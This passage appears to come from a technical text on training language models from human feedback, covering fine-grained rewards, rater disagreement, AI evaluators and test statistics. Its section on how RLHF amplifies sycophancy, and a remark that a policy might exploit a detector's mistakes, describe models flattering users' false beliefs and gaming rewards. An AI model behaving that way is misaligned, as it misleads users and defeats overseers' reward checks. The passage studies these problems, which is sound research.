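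In the example, the remark about bakeries raises the total reward by 0.2 even when the relevance model marks it as irrelevant, because a sentence without factual errors earns 0.5 and one irrelevant sub-sentence subtracts only 0.3. The factual model is also less reliable than usual here, because its training data left out sentences marked only as irrelevant.

### What Wu and colleagues achieved

Wu and colleagues first tested only the placement of rewards. They had GPT-2 large, a model from 2019, continue sentences from the web that tend to make it produce toxic text. Perspective, a tool trained on millions of human judgements, scored toxicity from 0 to 1. The holistic reward was 1 minus the score of the finished text. The sentence-level reward was the score before each sentence minus the score after it. If toxicity goes from 0 to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 over three sentences, the rewards are -0.1,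 -0.4 and +0.1.

These add up to -0.4, while the holistic reward is 0.6. The two totals always differ by the same constant, so both versions rank texts in the same order and differ only in when the policy receives feedback. Sentence-level rewards nevertheless reduced toxicity much more and produced more fluent text. Wu and colleagues averaged the toxicity scores of the most toxic of four continuations for each prompt. The average was 0.192 for the untrained model, 0.130 with the holistic reward and 0.081 with sentence-level rewards.

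Part of the gain may come from tuning, because the settings were chosen separately for each version and the sentence-level version ended up with a weaker drift penalty (0.1 against 0.3). Perspective provided both the reward and the test scores, so the result does not show how toxic people would find the texts.

For long answers, they used T5-large and changed the kind of feedback as well as its placement:

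| Policy | Sub-sentences passed as relevant | Sentences passed as factual | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.3% | 74.9% | -0.053 |
| Trained on overall preferences | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 |
| Trained on three rewards | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |

These scores come from the same three reward models that trained the last policy, which gives that policy an advantage over the others. Raters also narrowly preferred its answers to those of the policy trained on overall preferences. Its automatic relevance score only equals the starting model's, though raters found slightly fewer irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent sub-sentences in its answers. The extra reward models added only about 1% to training time.

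### Training directly on marked text

Later researchers used marked spans without training reward models on them. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had raters highlight what they liked and disliked in answers by Llama 3.1 8B and tick reasons for each highlight. Llama then rewrote each answer one disliked span at a time, from left to right. The researchers paired each new version with the one before it and treated the newer one as preferred. This gave 277 chains of rewrites with 1,303 steps.

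Four people then compared the trained models' answers to 40 new prompts. The scores below are Elo ratings, which come from chess:

| Preference pairs used in training | Elo |
|---|---|
| two sampled answers, ranked by a rater | 1465 |
| original answer and first edit | 1525 |
| original answer and final rewrite | 1612 |
| every step of the chain | 1634 |

The 169-point gap between the first and last rows means the model trained on chains should win about 73% of comparisons. With only 263 comparisons, the true figure could be from 51% to 81%. The advantage of using every step over only the final rewrite was not statistically significant. Marking spans in a pair of answers took 455 seconds, slightly longer than the 419 seconds for simply choosing between them.

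The raters agreed moderately on which answer was better (a kappa of 0.47 on 100 shared items), but hardly at all on exact spans and reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this low agreement reflects omissions rather than active disagreement. Raters did not have to mark every fault, so they may have skipped spans that they would have accepted as faulty if asked. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it by asking raters to check each other's marks. Each chain follows one rater's marks, so if one rater deletes detail and another asks for more, their pairs train the policy in opposite directions. Showing some of the edits to a second rater would reveal how often raters conflict in this way.

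In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) took its feedback from engineers' ordinary conversations with a coding assistant. An AI evaluator read each user reply and labelled the assistant's preceding work as positive, neutral or negative. For example, the reply "No, revert it" counts as negative. Each label covers everything the assistant did in response to one request, a much longer span than a marked phrase. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of labels were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive.

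The training method, Span-KTO, uses the ratio of each span's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. It raises this ratio for positive spans, lowers it for negative ones, and trains the policy to imitate neutral text. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, the policy solved 59.8% of tasks, compared with 54.2% for a model that imitated all the text equally. On the company's internal Aone-bench, the figures were 28.1% and 14.8%.

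Ignoring the negative spans lowered the average score over three benchmarks to 37.2%, from 41.8% for a model that imitated everything. A rejected attempt can still contain a lot of useful code.

Each conversation has only one user, so these labels can't show whether another engineer would have objected to the same work. The AI evaluator did assess whether the user's complaint was fair, but that assessment doesn't come from a second user.

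### How a disputed criterion can affect length

The three rewards in the study by Wu and colleagues pull against each other. More background makes an answer more complete but gives the relevance model more to reject. Early in training, the relevance reward rose quickly while completeness fell. After about 250 steps both trends reversed, and later the rewards settled into a balance. Where they settled depended on the weights. The researchers changed the weight of relevance and left the other two alone:

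| Relevance weight | Passed as relevant | Passed as factual | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | -0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 110 |

In a separate test, removing the relevance reward increased the average answer length from 102 to 179, and the policy copied large parts of the source passages. Removing the factual reward shortened answers to 78. Wu and colleagues explain that the policy then answered without consulting the passages and often made things up. Answers may also have become shorter because each sentence that passes the factual check earns 0.5, so the factual reward favors longer answers. A true but irrelevant sentence with two sub-sentences receives a net reward of −0.3 at a relevance weight of 0.4, −0.1 at 0.3 and +0.1 at 0.2.

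All the sampled errors of the relevance model involved background information, and the model rarely marked a direct answer to the question as irrelevant. The relevance reward is therefore least reliable for background sentences, which a policy can add or leave out.

Training probably turns this uncertainty into steady pressure on length. One rater may accept a sentence of background that another rejects, but the reward model has to give it a single score and will probably give similar sentences similar scores. Over thousands of questions, the policy would then learn to include or omit that kind of background consistently, even though the raters disagreed case by case.

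The study did not test this inference. Changing the weight would alter the length even if all raters agreed about relevance, so the lengths in the table are not evidence of disagreement. A direct test would train one relevance model on the stricter raters and another on the more lenient ones, train a policy with each using the same reward weights, and compare the lengths of their answers. If the inference is right, the policy trained on strict raters should write shorter answers, which would mean that the developer's choice of raters affects answer length.

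### How training enlarges a small tilt

The earlier 70/30 example showed that policy training can turn a majority into near unanimity. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study this for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers to a prompt that agree with the user. After ideal training, the share becomes

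$$p' = \frac{p\, m_1}{p\, m_1 + (1-p)\, m_0}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing answers and $m_0$ is the same average over the answers that correct the user. (Shapira and colleagues use $\beta$ for the strength of training. Here it remains the weight of the drift penalty, so a lower $\beta$ means stronger training.)

Suppose raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 55% of the time, and all answers within each group are equally good. The reward gap is then $\log(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.2$. If 20% of the starting model's answers agree with the user, training changes the share as follows:

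| Drift penalty $\beta$ | Agreeing answers if raters choose them 55% of the time | Agreeing answers if raters choose them 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 17% |
| 0.3 | 33% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 3% |
| 0.05 | 93% | 0.5% |

With the penalty Stiennon and colleagues used (0.05), shifting ten percentage points of the vote from one side to the other takes the policy from almost never agreeing to almost always agreeing. The same calculation applies to any feature that divides raters, such as length or tone. With only a few dozen raters, which ones happen to be hired could decide which side of 50% the vote falls on.

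The average vote does not always predict the direction of the change. Suppose ten agreeing answers compete with a correction, and raters prefer nine of them to the correction 60% of the time but the tenth only 2% of the time. The agreeing answers have a slightly lower average reward than the correction because the tenth scores so low, so very weak training would make agreement a little rarer. But at $\beta = 1$, $m_1$ is already 1.35 and $m_0$ is 1, so agreement becomes more common, mostly because training raises the probability of the nine preferred answers and the tenth has little effect.

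Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions and added a user's opinion, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and public reward models scored them. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.

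They then had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Sampling more answers made sycophancy more common on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less common on the others. A policy trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its starting model.

The two sets of answers came from different instructions, which may have made the agreeing answers more encouraging, so the reward models may have responded partly to style. But the selection test used answers written without those instructions, and its results still moved in the predicted direction.

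Shapira and colleagues also suggest that the bias might come from raters who write their own prompts, since they may prefer answers that confirm their own mistakes. Having other people judge the answers might therefore reduce sycophancy, but Shapira and colleagues have not tested this conjecture.

Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

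$$\lambda = \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

If this is negative, no penalty is needed. In the 55% example, the penalty equals the reward gap of 0.2 and keeps agreement at 20%. They prove that this correction changes the trained policy as little as possible while keeping sycophancy from rising, but they have not trained a policy with it. The correction needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and the policy might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. It would be harder to justify for length or tone, because the starting model's behavior is no better a standard there than the raters' votes.

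### Following label errors through to the policy

Some experiments change the labels and measure the resulting policy. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), raters mislabelled 5 to 10% of comparisons. Simulated errors at those rates had little effect on most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) tested how several types and rates of simulated preference noise affected summarization and dialogue. More noise could harm the trained model considerably, and filtering the data was the most effective remedy. This supports cleaning up careless mistakes, but is weaker evidence about how to handle lasting disagreement between raters.

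Results from simulated robots are a reason to be careful with the word "noise". *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human preferences contradicted the task's own reward formula in 60% of cases on one dataset of hand movements and 55% on another. The paper treats these contradictions as noisy labels. It tests the effect of noise by adding random errors to the labels for a four-legged robot, and finds that performance dropped once the error rate approached 50%.

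But raters who choose at random should contradict the formula only about half the time. If the 60% rate is not due to chance, those raters may have judged the movements by a standard of their own. More labels from them would train the policy to follow that standard more closely, so the developer should find out what it is before discarding the data.

Changing the raters can also affect the policy, as the earlier difference between policies trained on women's and men's ratings suggests. Ali and colleagues had one AI evaluator, GPT-4o-mini, score both policies for toxicity. Their result shows that the mix of raters changed the policy's behaviour, but it does not show whether women or men were happier with the policy trained on their own group's ratings.

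### Cautious rewards

A developer can limit the damage from an unreliable reward by training the policy on a more cautious score. Yan and colleagues built a reward model with five outputs, or heads, on a shared base. Each head predicts a mean and a standard deviation, and training assigns each example to one head at random. They use the most confident head as the nominal reward and combine it with the worst case:

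$$J = \lambda J_{\text{nominal}} + (1-\lambda) J_{\text{worst}}$$

Here $J$ is the goal of policy training, and $J_{\text{worst}}$ uses the lowest of the five rewards. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary training on one reward, while $\lambda = 0$ gives training on the worst case alone. They argue that worst-case training is too conservative and tends to produce mediocre results everywhere. It also depends entirely on having the right set of possible rewards, since one badly wrong reward head could give a good answer a low score that overrides the others.

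At $\lambda = 0.4$, average accuracy on a range of benchmarks was 0.99% higher than with ordinary training after 200 steps and 2.42% higher after 800. At $\lambda = 0.6$, the gains were 1.40% and 2.03%. Meanwhile, ordinary training made the model worse at some tasks, including school mathematics. Yan and colleagues think that scoring a bad answer too highly does more harm than scoring a good one too low, because a prompt usually has other good answers that the policy can still find. In their test, training on the lowest reward beat training on the highest on 12 of 16 benchmarks.

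The experiments also tested random rewards. Performance fell most with a single random reward, less with the lowest of several, and least with a constant reward, which provides no training signal. The lowest of five random scores varies about a third less than a single score, so it changes the policy less.

This helps protect against errors in the reward model, but it does little for raters in the minority. The five heads are trained on random samples of the same pooled judgements. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, all five heads would learn this with enough data, and even the lowest score would favour A. The benchmarks also mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so the gains do not show that more people liked the answers.

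A related method subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each answer's average score. If the uncertainty comes from several reward models trained on the same data, it too mainly reflects what they have not yet learned. A distributional reward model can include disagreement between raters in its spread, in which case the penalty teaches the policy to avoid divisive answers. This makes sense for medical advice, where a bad answer can do serious harm, but less sense for a joke or a poem, which can be good because some people love it.

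### Choosing whom the policy should satisfy

Other methods try to represent different people in the policy's training. MaxMin-RLHF, a method from 2024, estimates separate rewards for groups of raters and trains the policy to raise the average reward of whichever group is worst off. The earlier example with two equal-sized groups shows how this differs from other rules. Group 1's satisfaction with answers X, Y and Z is 6, 1 and 2, and group 2's is 3, 9 and 2. Ignoring the drift penalty, the rules give:

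| Rule | What the policy writes | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward from pooled votes | X | 6 | 3 |
| Highest average satisfaction | Y | 1 | 9 |
| Average minus twice the standard deviation | Z | 2 | 2 |
| Best result for the worse-off group | X 73% of the time, Y 27% | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| A separate policy for each group | X for group 1, Y for group 2 | 6 | 9 |

A strong penalty for disagreement selects Z, although both groups prefer X. The worst-off rule gives both groups the same average, but only because the policy mixes two answers, so each person in group 1 gets the answer they dislike about a quarter of the time. The rule can also give a very small group as much influence as everyone else combined.

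The rule compares rewards across groups, so it needs a common scale, which choices between pairs of answers don't provide. The developer also has to decide which groups count. If the groups are demographic, much of the disagreement will remain within them, and someone with unusual tastes may be no better off than before.

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker and Chadwick, 2022) describes a 70-billion-parameter model that wrote statements meant to win approval from a group of people with different opinions. A reward model predicted how much each person would like a statement. A separate formula combined these predictions, so the developers could explicitly choose how much weight to give the least satisfied person. People preferred the model's statements to those of a prompted language model more than 70% of the time.

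The method also performed better than a version without this final ranking. But it requires some information about each member of the group, and it is designed to find a statement that everyone can accept, which is unnecessary when one person asks for something for themselves, such as a bedtime story.

When different people can get different answers, adjustable policies avoid much of the conflict. Wu and colleagues tried three weights for the relevance reward, which in effect offered a choice between short, medium and long answers. In 24 of 30 examples they inspected, the short version was more relevant and the long one more complete and factual. However, each setting required its own training run, and a user who wanted only brevity would also get more factual errors.

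*Group Preference Optimization* (2023) adapts a model to a group from a few examples of its opinions. It matched groups' answers to opinion surveys better than the best alternative did, by an average of 7.1% across 22 demographic groups in the United States and 8.4% across 14 countries. Survey answers are easier to check than whether members of a group like the model's longer answers. The method also did well at matching individuals, which avoids treating a person as a typical member of a group.

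Adapting to individuals requires data about them, which new users have not yet provided. Personalization also makes sycophancy harder to avoid. A policy should learn that a user likes short answers, but it may also learn from the same feedback to confirm the user's false beliefs. The developer therefore still has to decide which preferences users may set for themselves and which standards, such as accuracy, apply to everyone.

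## Using AI evaluators beside or instead of people

Several of the studies above used AI evaluators to score their trained policies, and the Qwen Team also used one to label users' replies. AI evaluators are attractive mainly because they cost less than people. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 21 language models to compare 50,013 pairs of answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. Each model compared every pair in both orders, which took 182.7 million judgements in total. At the 50 cents a judgement assumed earlier, human raters would have cost about $91 million.

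An AI evaluator also works from the same written criteria however many answers it judges, and it can give fine-grained feedback where qualified raters are scarce. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, needed labels for 2,400 answers about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. An AI evaluator first checked whether each answer attempted the question or declined it. It then judged each attempt separately on correctness, completeness and faithfulness to the supplied passages. The instructions specified in advance how to label some borderline cases. For example, an answer was "unsupported" if its main conclusion lacked support, but only "partially supported" if just a side remark did.

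### Three meanings of consistency

Developers may call an AI evaluator consistent because it gives the same verdict when it judges the same response again, because its verdicts match those of other evaluators, or because they match people's verdicts. An evaluator can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others.

A model will usually give the same reply to the same prompt if the randomness in its word choice is switched off. Swapping the order of the two answers is a harder test of consistency. The two smallest models that Cao and colleagues tested picked the second answer about 80% of the time, both before and after the swap. The other 19 models picked the same answer in both orders in 27% to 64% of attribute comparisons. The rest include cases where a model found no clear difference, so not all of them are contradictions.

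When the same 21 models chose an overall winner, any two of them agreed on 74% of pairs on average. They matched the datasets' own labels about 66% of the time, ranging from 48% to 73%. Those labels came from a mix of people, other models and benchmarks. The gap could mean that the models share leanings that the labels do not reflect, but errors in the labels would also produce such a gap.

### A low kappa with stable training pairs

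Franzone and colleagues had Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 4 31B and Nemotron 3 120B label all the answers again to see how much the labels depended on the choice of evaluator. The original evaluator was GPT-OSS-120B.

| Criterion | Answers | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted or declined | 2,400 | 99.9% | 50.1% | 0.998 |
| Faithfulness | 1,139 | 84.3% | 74.7% | 0.379 |
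| Correctness | 1,139 | 94.2% | 74.7% | 0.771 |
| Completeness | 1,139 | 91.5% | 69.4% | 0.722 |

The kappa for faithfulness is low partly because 86% of its labels were "fully supported", which raised the agreement expected by chance to 74.7%. The evaluators' agreement was 9.6 points above chance, out of a possible 25.3, which gives a kappa of 0.38.

Yet the preference pairs built from these labels hardly depended on the evaluator. Four models had answered each question from the same passages, and the researchers compared their answers two at a time. If the passages contained the answer, an attempt beat a refusal. The researchers compared two attempts on faithfulness, then correctness, then completeness, and the first difference decided the winner. If the passages lacked the answer, only a refusal counted as right. The researchers discarded ties, which left 1,220 pairs. With the other evaluators'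 labels, 91.7% of the pairs kept the same winner and only 1.2% reversed.

Both results hold because in 957 of the 1,220 pairs the winner depends on whether an answer attempted the question, and the evaluators almost never disagreed about that. About 955 of these pairs (99.8%) kept their winner. In total, 1,119 pairs did, so only about 164 of the other 263 (62%) kept theirs. Most of the pairs that did not keep their winner became ties, because a different grade on one criterion often makes two answers equal rather than reversing their order.

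The 91.7% is therefore encouraging for a developer who mainly wants a model to decline when it lacks evidence, but the 62% matters more for teaching faithfulness. No lawyer checked the labels, so all four evaluators could have accepted the same unsupported conclusion. Franzone and colleagues recommend that legal experts check a sample.

Training on stable labels can also lead a model to rely on the wrong feature. In the legal pairs, a refusal was about 11 tokens long and the attempted answer it was paired with about 100, so a model could partly rely on length. Training on these pairs raised the accuracy of one 8-billion-parameter model from 59.3% to only 61.9%. After the researchers rewrote answers to make their lengths more similar, it reached 81.8%. The test included answers rewritten in the same way, which may account for some of the gain. Checking whether evaluators agreed would not have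 revealed the problem with length.

### Agreeing about attributes but not about the winner

Cao and colleagues asked each evaluator which answer was better overall and, in separate prompts, which answer had more of each attribute. On a question about home workouts, 19 evaluators split 8 to 11 over the better answer. All 19 rated the second answer more specific, and all 18 that gave a steady verdict on insight rated the first more insightful. Across the whole collection, two evaluators agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons when they chose different winners and 91.9% when they chose the same one.

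Ziegler and colleagues hoped for this pattern from people when they suggested asking raters to describe faults. Cao and colleagues ran a small check with seven raters and 23 pairs, 21 of which had divided the evaluators. The raters agreed on the winner 62.1% of the time and on attributes 92.3% of the time. But the researchers had picked cases whose differences were easy to inspect, and asked about only two or three attributes in each. The check shows that people can also agree more on attributes than on the winner, but it gives little evidence of how common this is.

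A larger weakness of the evaluators' 85.9% agreement is that it includes only comparisons where each evaluator picked the same answer in both orders. About 22% of the attribute comparisons met this condition on pairs where the evaluators chose different winners. With one reading of each attribute instead of two, agreement falls to 69.5%. When an appendix also counts "no clear difference" as a verdict, kappa is lower for attributes (0.425) than for overall choices (0.491), which reverses the main result. So the evaluators usually agree on the direction of a clear difference, but often disagree on whether there is one.

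Agreement also depends on the attribute. Among evaluators that chose different winners, agreement was 91.5% for harmfulness but 64.2% for factual accuracy. This may be partly a selection effect, because evaluators that disagree about an answer's factual accuracy are more likely to choose different winners.

The researchers estimated how much each attribute mattered to an evaluator by fitting weights that predict its overall choices from its attribute judgements. The weights were stable for each evaluator but differed between evaluators, with an average correlation of 0.61. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave empathy more weight than correctness. A developer who asks such a model for an overall verdict adopts its weights, probably without knowing what they are.

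Cao and colleagues also fitted new weights to the labels of each dataset without changing the attribute judgements. This raised average agreement with the labels on new pairs from 66.5% to 72.0%. With 256 labels per dataset, it worked better than fine-tuning for all four models they compared, though fine-tuning on all the data did better for three of them. The same method could fit separate weights to each rater's choices, which would show whether a rater objects more to padding or to omissions. The study fitted only one set of weights per dataset, so this remains untested.

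### Why three evaluators add little to one

A panel of AI evaluators looks like a cheap substitute for a panel of raters, but votes add information only to the extent that the voters make different mistakes. A standard formula converts $n$ votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of two evaluators. If $\rho$ is 0, the panel is worth as many independent votes as it has members, and if $\rho$ is 1, it is worth one vote.

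*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. Each model chose the answer labeled as better 91 to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. Their three votes were therefore equivalent to $3/(1 + 2 \times 0.56)$, or about 1.4, independent votes.

The correlation also shows how often one evaluator repeats another's mistake. If two evaluators are each wrong on 8% of pairs and their errors are independent, the second is wrong on 8% of the pairs the first gets wrong. With a correlation of 0.56, that share rises to $0.08 + 0.56 \times 0.92$, or about 60%.

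Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number of votes does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. The next table therefore compares the majority vote's actual accuracy with the accuracy expected if errors were independent, calculated from the evaluators' average accuracy. The second column uses 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about safety.

| | RewardBench | PKU-SafeRLHF |
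|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of one evaluator | 92% | 71% |
| Majority of three, if errors were independent | 98% | 80% |
| Actual majority of three | 93.3% | 68.0% |

On RewardBench, the two extra evaluators added about one point instead of six. On the safety pairs, the majority vote did slightly worse than the average evaluator. Choosing models from different companies barely helped, since their errors had a correlation of 0.42 on RewardBench, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. Errors were much less correlated between strong models and small open ones (0.07), but a mixed panel of 11 was right on only 91.5% of the RewardBench pairs, probably because the small models made many more mistakes.

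Older models behaved similarly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge whether one sentence follows from another. On 1,000 items with 100 human labels each, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority label matched the most common human label on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine models agreed, their label matched the most common human label only 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% expected from independent voters. Kohli also cites a 2025 study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, in which models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks.

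Both papers count any departure from the reference label as an error. Kohli drew a third of the items from those that divided people most, where the most common label may have had only narrow support. Suppose 45 of 100 raters chose one label and 40 chose another. If nine models all choose the second, they are counted as sharing an error, even though their reading may be defensible. The models would then be less error-prone than they look, but they would be no better as a panel, because none of them would represent the 45 raters who chose the first label.

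### Verdicts on pairs that divide raters

*Diverging Preferences* measured how often an AI evaluator picks a winner when raters disagree. The evaluator used the Arena-Hard prompt and could declare a tie. When reporting the results, the paper names the prompt but not the model used as the evaluator.

| Kind of pair | Winner named, MultiPref | Winner named, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 73.1% | 64.6% |
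| Agreed tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Contested, all | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Contested, raters strongly prefer opposite answers | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the evaluator named a winner as often on contested pairs as on agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner somewhat less often on contested pairs overall, but not on the pairs that divided raters most. If these figures come from the same 500 held-out pairs per dataset as the reward model tests, the rates for all contested pairs have margins of error of about 6 points on MultiPref and 9 on HelpSteer2, so the lower rate on HelpSteer2 could be due to chance.

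If 70% of raters prefer A, naming A the winner is the best guess about what the next rater will choose. But counting that guess as a full win is harmful, because a policy that writes what the other 30% want then loses every time.

When raters disagreed about requests that might be harmful, the evaluator also tended to favour answers that complied over those that refused. The complying answer won 68.4% of these comparisons, lost 18.4% and tied 13.2%. Between two refusals, the evaluator favoured those that encouraged the user to seek professional help (76.7% wins, 11.6% losses) and those that criticised the user's request or values (65.0% wins, 25.0% losses). Refusals that only said the model could not help lost 70.7% of the time.

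These percentages probably rest on few examples. The first set fits 26, 7 and 5 pairs out of 38 exactly, and the others fit samples of 20 to 43. The results also don't include how the raters divided on these pairs. If most raters also preferred the complying answer, the evaluator was following the majority and had no particular bias towards compliance. Either way, a policy that refuses whenever some users would want it to will score badly with such an evaluator. This is one argument for removing contested prompts from general benchmarks.

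The evaluator showed a similar bias on ambiguous requests. It gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to answers that asked the user what they meant. Both are reasonable ways to handle an unclear request, but training a policy to ask first would lower its score.

Newer models may rate more pairs as ties. The studies by Cao and Hossain scored their 2026 evaluators against one reference label per pair, so the accuracy scores don't show whether this is true. A developer with several votes per pair can check by running the current evaluator on pairs where raters agreed and pairs where they disagreed, then comparing how often it picks a winner in each group.

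### Combining AI evaluators with raters

AI evaluators can help decide which items people should judge. On 23% of the pairs in Cao and colleagues' collection, at least a third of the evaluators that named a winner sided with the minority. Sending those pairs to five raters each would take an average of 1.15 human judgements per pair across the whole collection, slightly more than having one person judge every pair.

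But nobody has shown that the pairs evaluators disagree on are the same ones raters disagree on. Cao and colleagues did not compare the two, and evaluators with shared leanings may all agree on a pair that raters disagree on. The developer should therefore also send raters a random 5% of the remaining pairs. This brings the total to about 1.34 judgements per pair and gives an estimate of how many contested pairs the evaluators miss.

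A 2025 framework by Jung and colleagues, cited by Kohli, instead uses a single evaluator's confidence to decide when to pass an item to people. Like the filter by Lin and colleagues, it can miss contested items, because an evaluator can be confident in its verdict on a pair that people disagree about.

An AI evaluator needs the same check against individual raters as a reward model before it replaces any human judgements. In the earlier population, 70% of raters always pick A and 30% always pick B. An evaluator that always picks A matches the majority label every time. It also matches a randomly chosen rater 70% of the time, whereas two randomly chosen raters match each other only 58% of the time. Both measures make it look better than a person, but measuring its agreement with each rater separately shows that it never agrees with 30% of them.

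Published results should give each evaluator's verdicts by criterion and kind of pair, because a panel's vote doesn't show where its members differ. In the legal study, this breakdown shows that decisions about declining were stable and those about faithfulness were much less so. Significance tests should count each pair once, however many evaluators voted on it. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs from one category of RewardBench and tested whether ten evaluators significantly preferred the designated answers. The result was significant in 79% of samples when they treated all 1,000 votes as independent, and in 52% when they treated each pair as one observation.

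## Testing the trained model when raters disagree

After training, a developer has to find out whether people prefer the new policy's answers. The easiest people to ask are the raters who already know the task. Wu and colleagues used the raters who had supplied the training feedback to evaluate answers to 200 test questions. The raters marked errors in each policy's answers, under the same instructions as before, and compared the answers in pairs.

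A test like this can repeat the assumption made in training. Suppose these 15 screened raters are unusually strict about background information. The relevance model learns their strictness, the policy leaves background out, and the same raters approve. The result would look just as good even if most readers wanted the background back. Success shows that the policy learned these raters' standard, which training can easily fail to achieve, but it is weak evidence that other people share that standard.

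A related problem occurs in datasets where a few people write most of the examples. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, found that models could recognise the most productive contributors and often did worse on examples from people who had contributed nothing to the training data. They recommend having different people write the training and test examples. For preferences, the average loss in accuracy may be small. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models were about three points less accurate on raters left out of training. But that average is weak evidence of the loss on criteria where tastes differ most, such as how much background to include.

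### What 200 comparisons can show

The raters judged the fine-grained policy's answer better overall on 30.5% of questions, worse on 24.5%, and tied on 45%. The table converts the published percentages to counts and adds a sign test, which is not in the paper. The test ignores ties and gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven.

| Question put to raters | Fine-grained policy compared with | Better | Worse | Tied | Probability by chance |
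|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | policy trained on overall preferences | 61 | 49 | 90 | 0.3 |
| Completeness | policy trained on overall preferences | 39 | 19 | 142 | 0.01 |
| Completeness | starting model | 46 | 23 | 131 | 0.01 |
| Completeness | model trained on human-written answers | 44 | 34 | 122 | 0.3 |

The overall result is compatible with no difference, because the fine-grained policy's lead of 6 percentage points has a margin of error of about 10 points. A study would need roughly 1,200 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a real lead of that size. The last row also weakens the paper's claim that the policy gave more complete answers than a model trained on human-written answers. The true uncertainty is probably larger than calculated, because the test treats 200 verdicts from a small group of people as independent.

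The evidence on completeness is stronger but narrower. It shows that these raters found less missing from the answers, under a definition that relied on a reference answer. A reader may still prefer a less complete answer because it is shorter. Raters weigh that trade-off when they compare answers overall, so a policy can improve on every criterion without winning more of these comparisons.

Each policy also had an advantage on the question it was trained for, which was completeness for the fine-grained policy and overall preference for the preference-trained policy. Wu and colleagues point out that the fine-grained policy did at least as well as the other on overall preference, which counts in its favour. But the reward model for overall preference predicted only 57.2% of raters' choices, so the preference-trained policy's advantage on that question was probably small.

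Raters also marked fewer relevance and factual errors in the fine-grained policy's answers. The error rates count sentences or parts of sentences, several of which come from the same answer, so a significance test should treat the answer as the unit of analysis. As in training, raters did not check irrelevant text for factual errors, so a policy whose false statements are mostly off topic would look more accurate than it is.

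Many ties probably occurred because the two responses differed little. When asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, both policies gave the same two sentences, and the one trained on overall preferences added a third about when Arthur Meighen led the Conservative Party. A developer can learn more from the same budget by leaving out nearly identical pairs, provided they report how many there were.

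### When disagreement cancels out

The choice of test raters would matter less if their differences averaged out over many questions. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined this using MultiPref, an existing dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers from six models. Jha treated the crowdworkers and the experts as two panels and checked how often the two panels disagreed on a pair and whether they ranked the models differently.

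The two experts disagreed on half of the pairs, which left their panel without a majority, so the main analysis uses only the 2,885 pairs on which both panels were unanimous. The panels gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these, counting a tie as a verdict, and named opposite winners on 9.2%. Jha repeated the analysis on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions that both its creators and recruited experts had judged. On 246 comparable items, the figures were 30.5% and 8.5%. Yet in both datasets, the two panels ranked the six models in the same order.

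The reversals may have little to do with expertise. If all raters came from one population that splits 80 to 20 on every pair, two unanimous panels of two would still choose opposite answers 11% of the time. Shuffling the four raters on each item into mixed panels would show how many reversals occur when the panels don't differ in expertise.

Reversals can change a ranking only if more of them favor one model than the other. Suppose two panels compare models P and Q on 1,000 questions and name opposite winners on 100 of them. If the second panel moves 50 wins from P to Q and 50 from Q to P, the totals stay the same. If it moves 80 to Q and only 20 to P, P's win rate falls by 6 points. Reversals caused by careless mistakes tend to balance out, but those caused by a consistent preference, such as for longer answers, don't if one model's answers fit that preference better.

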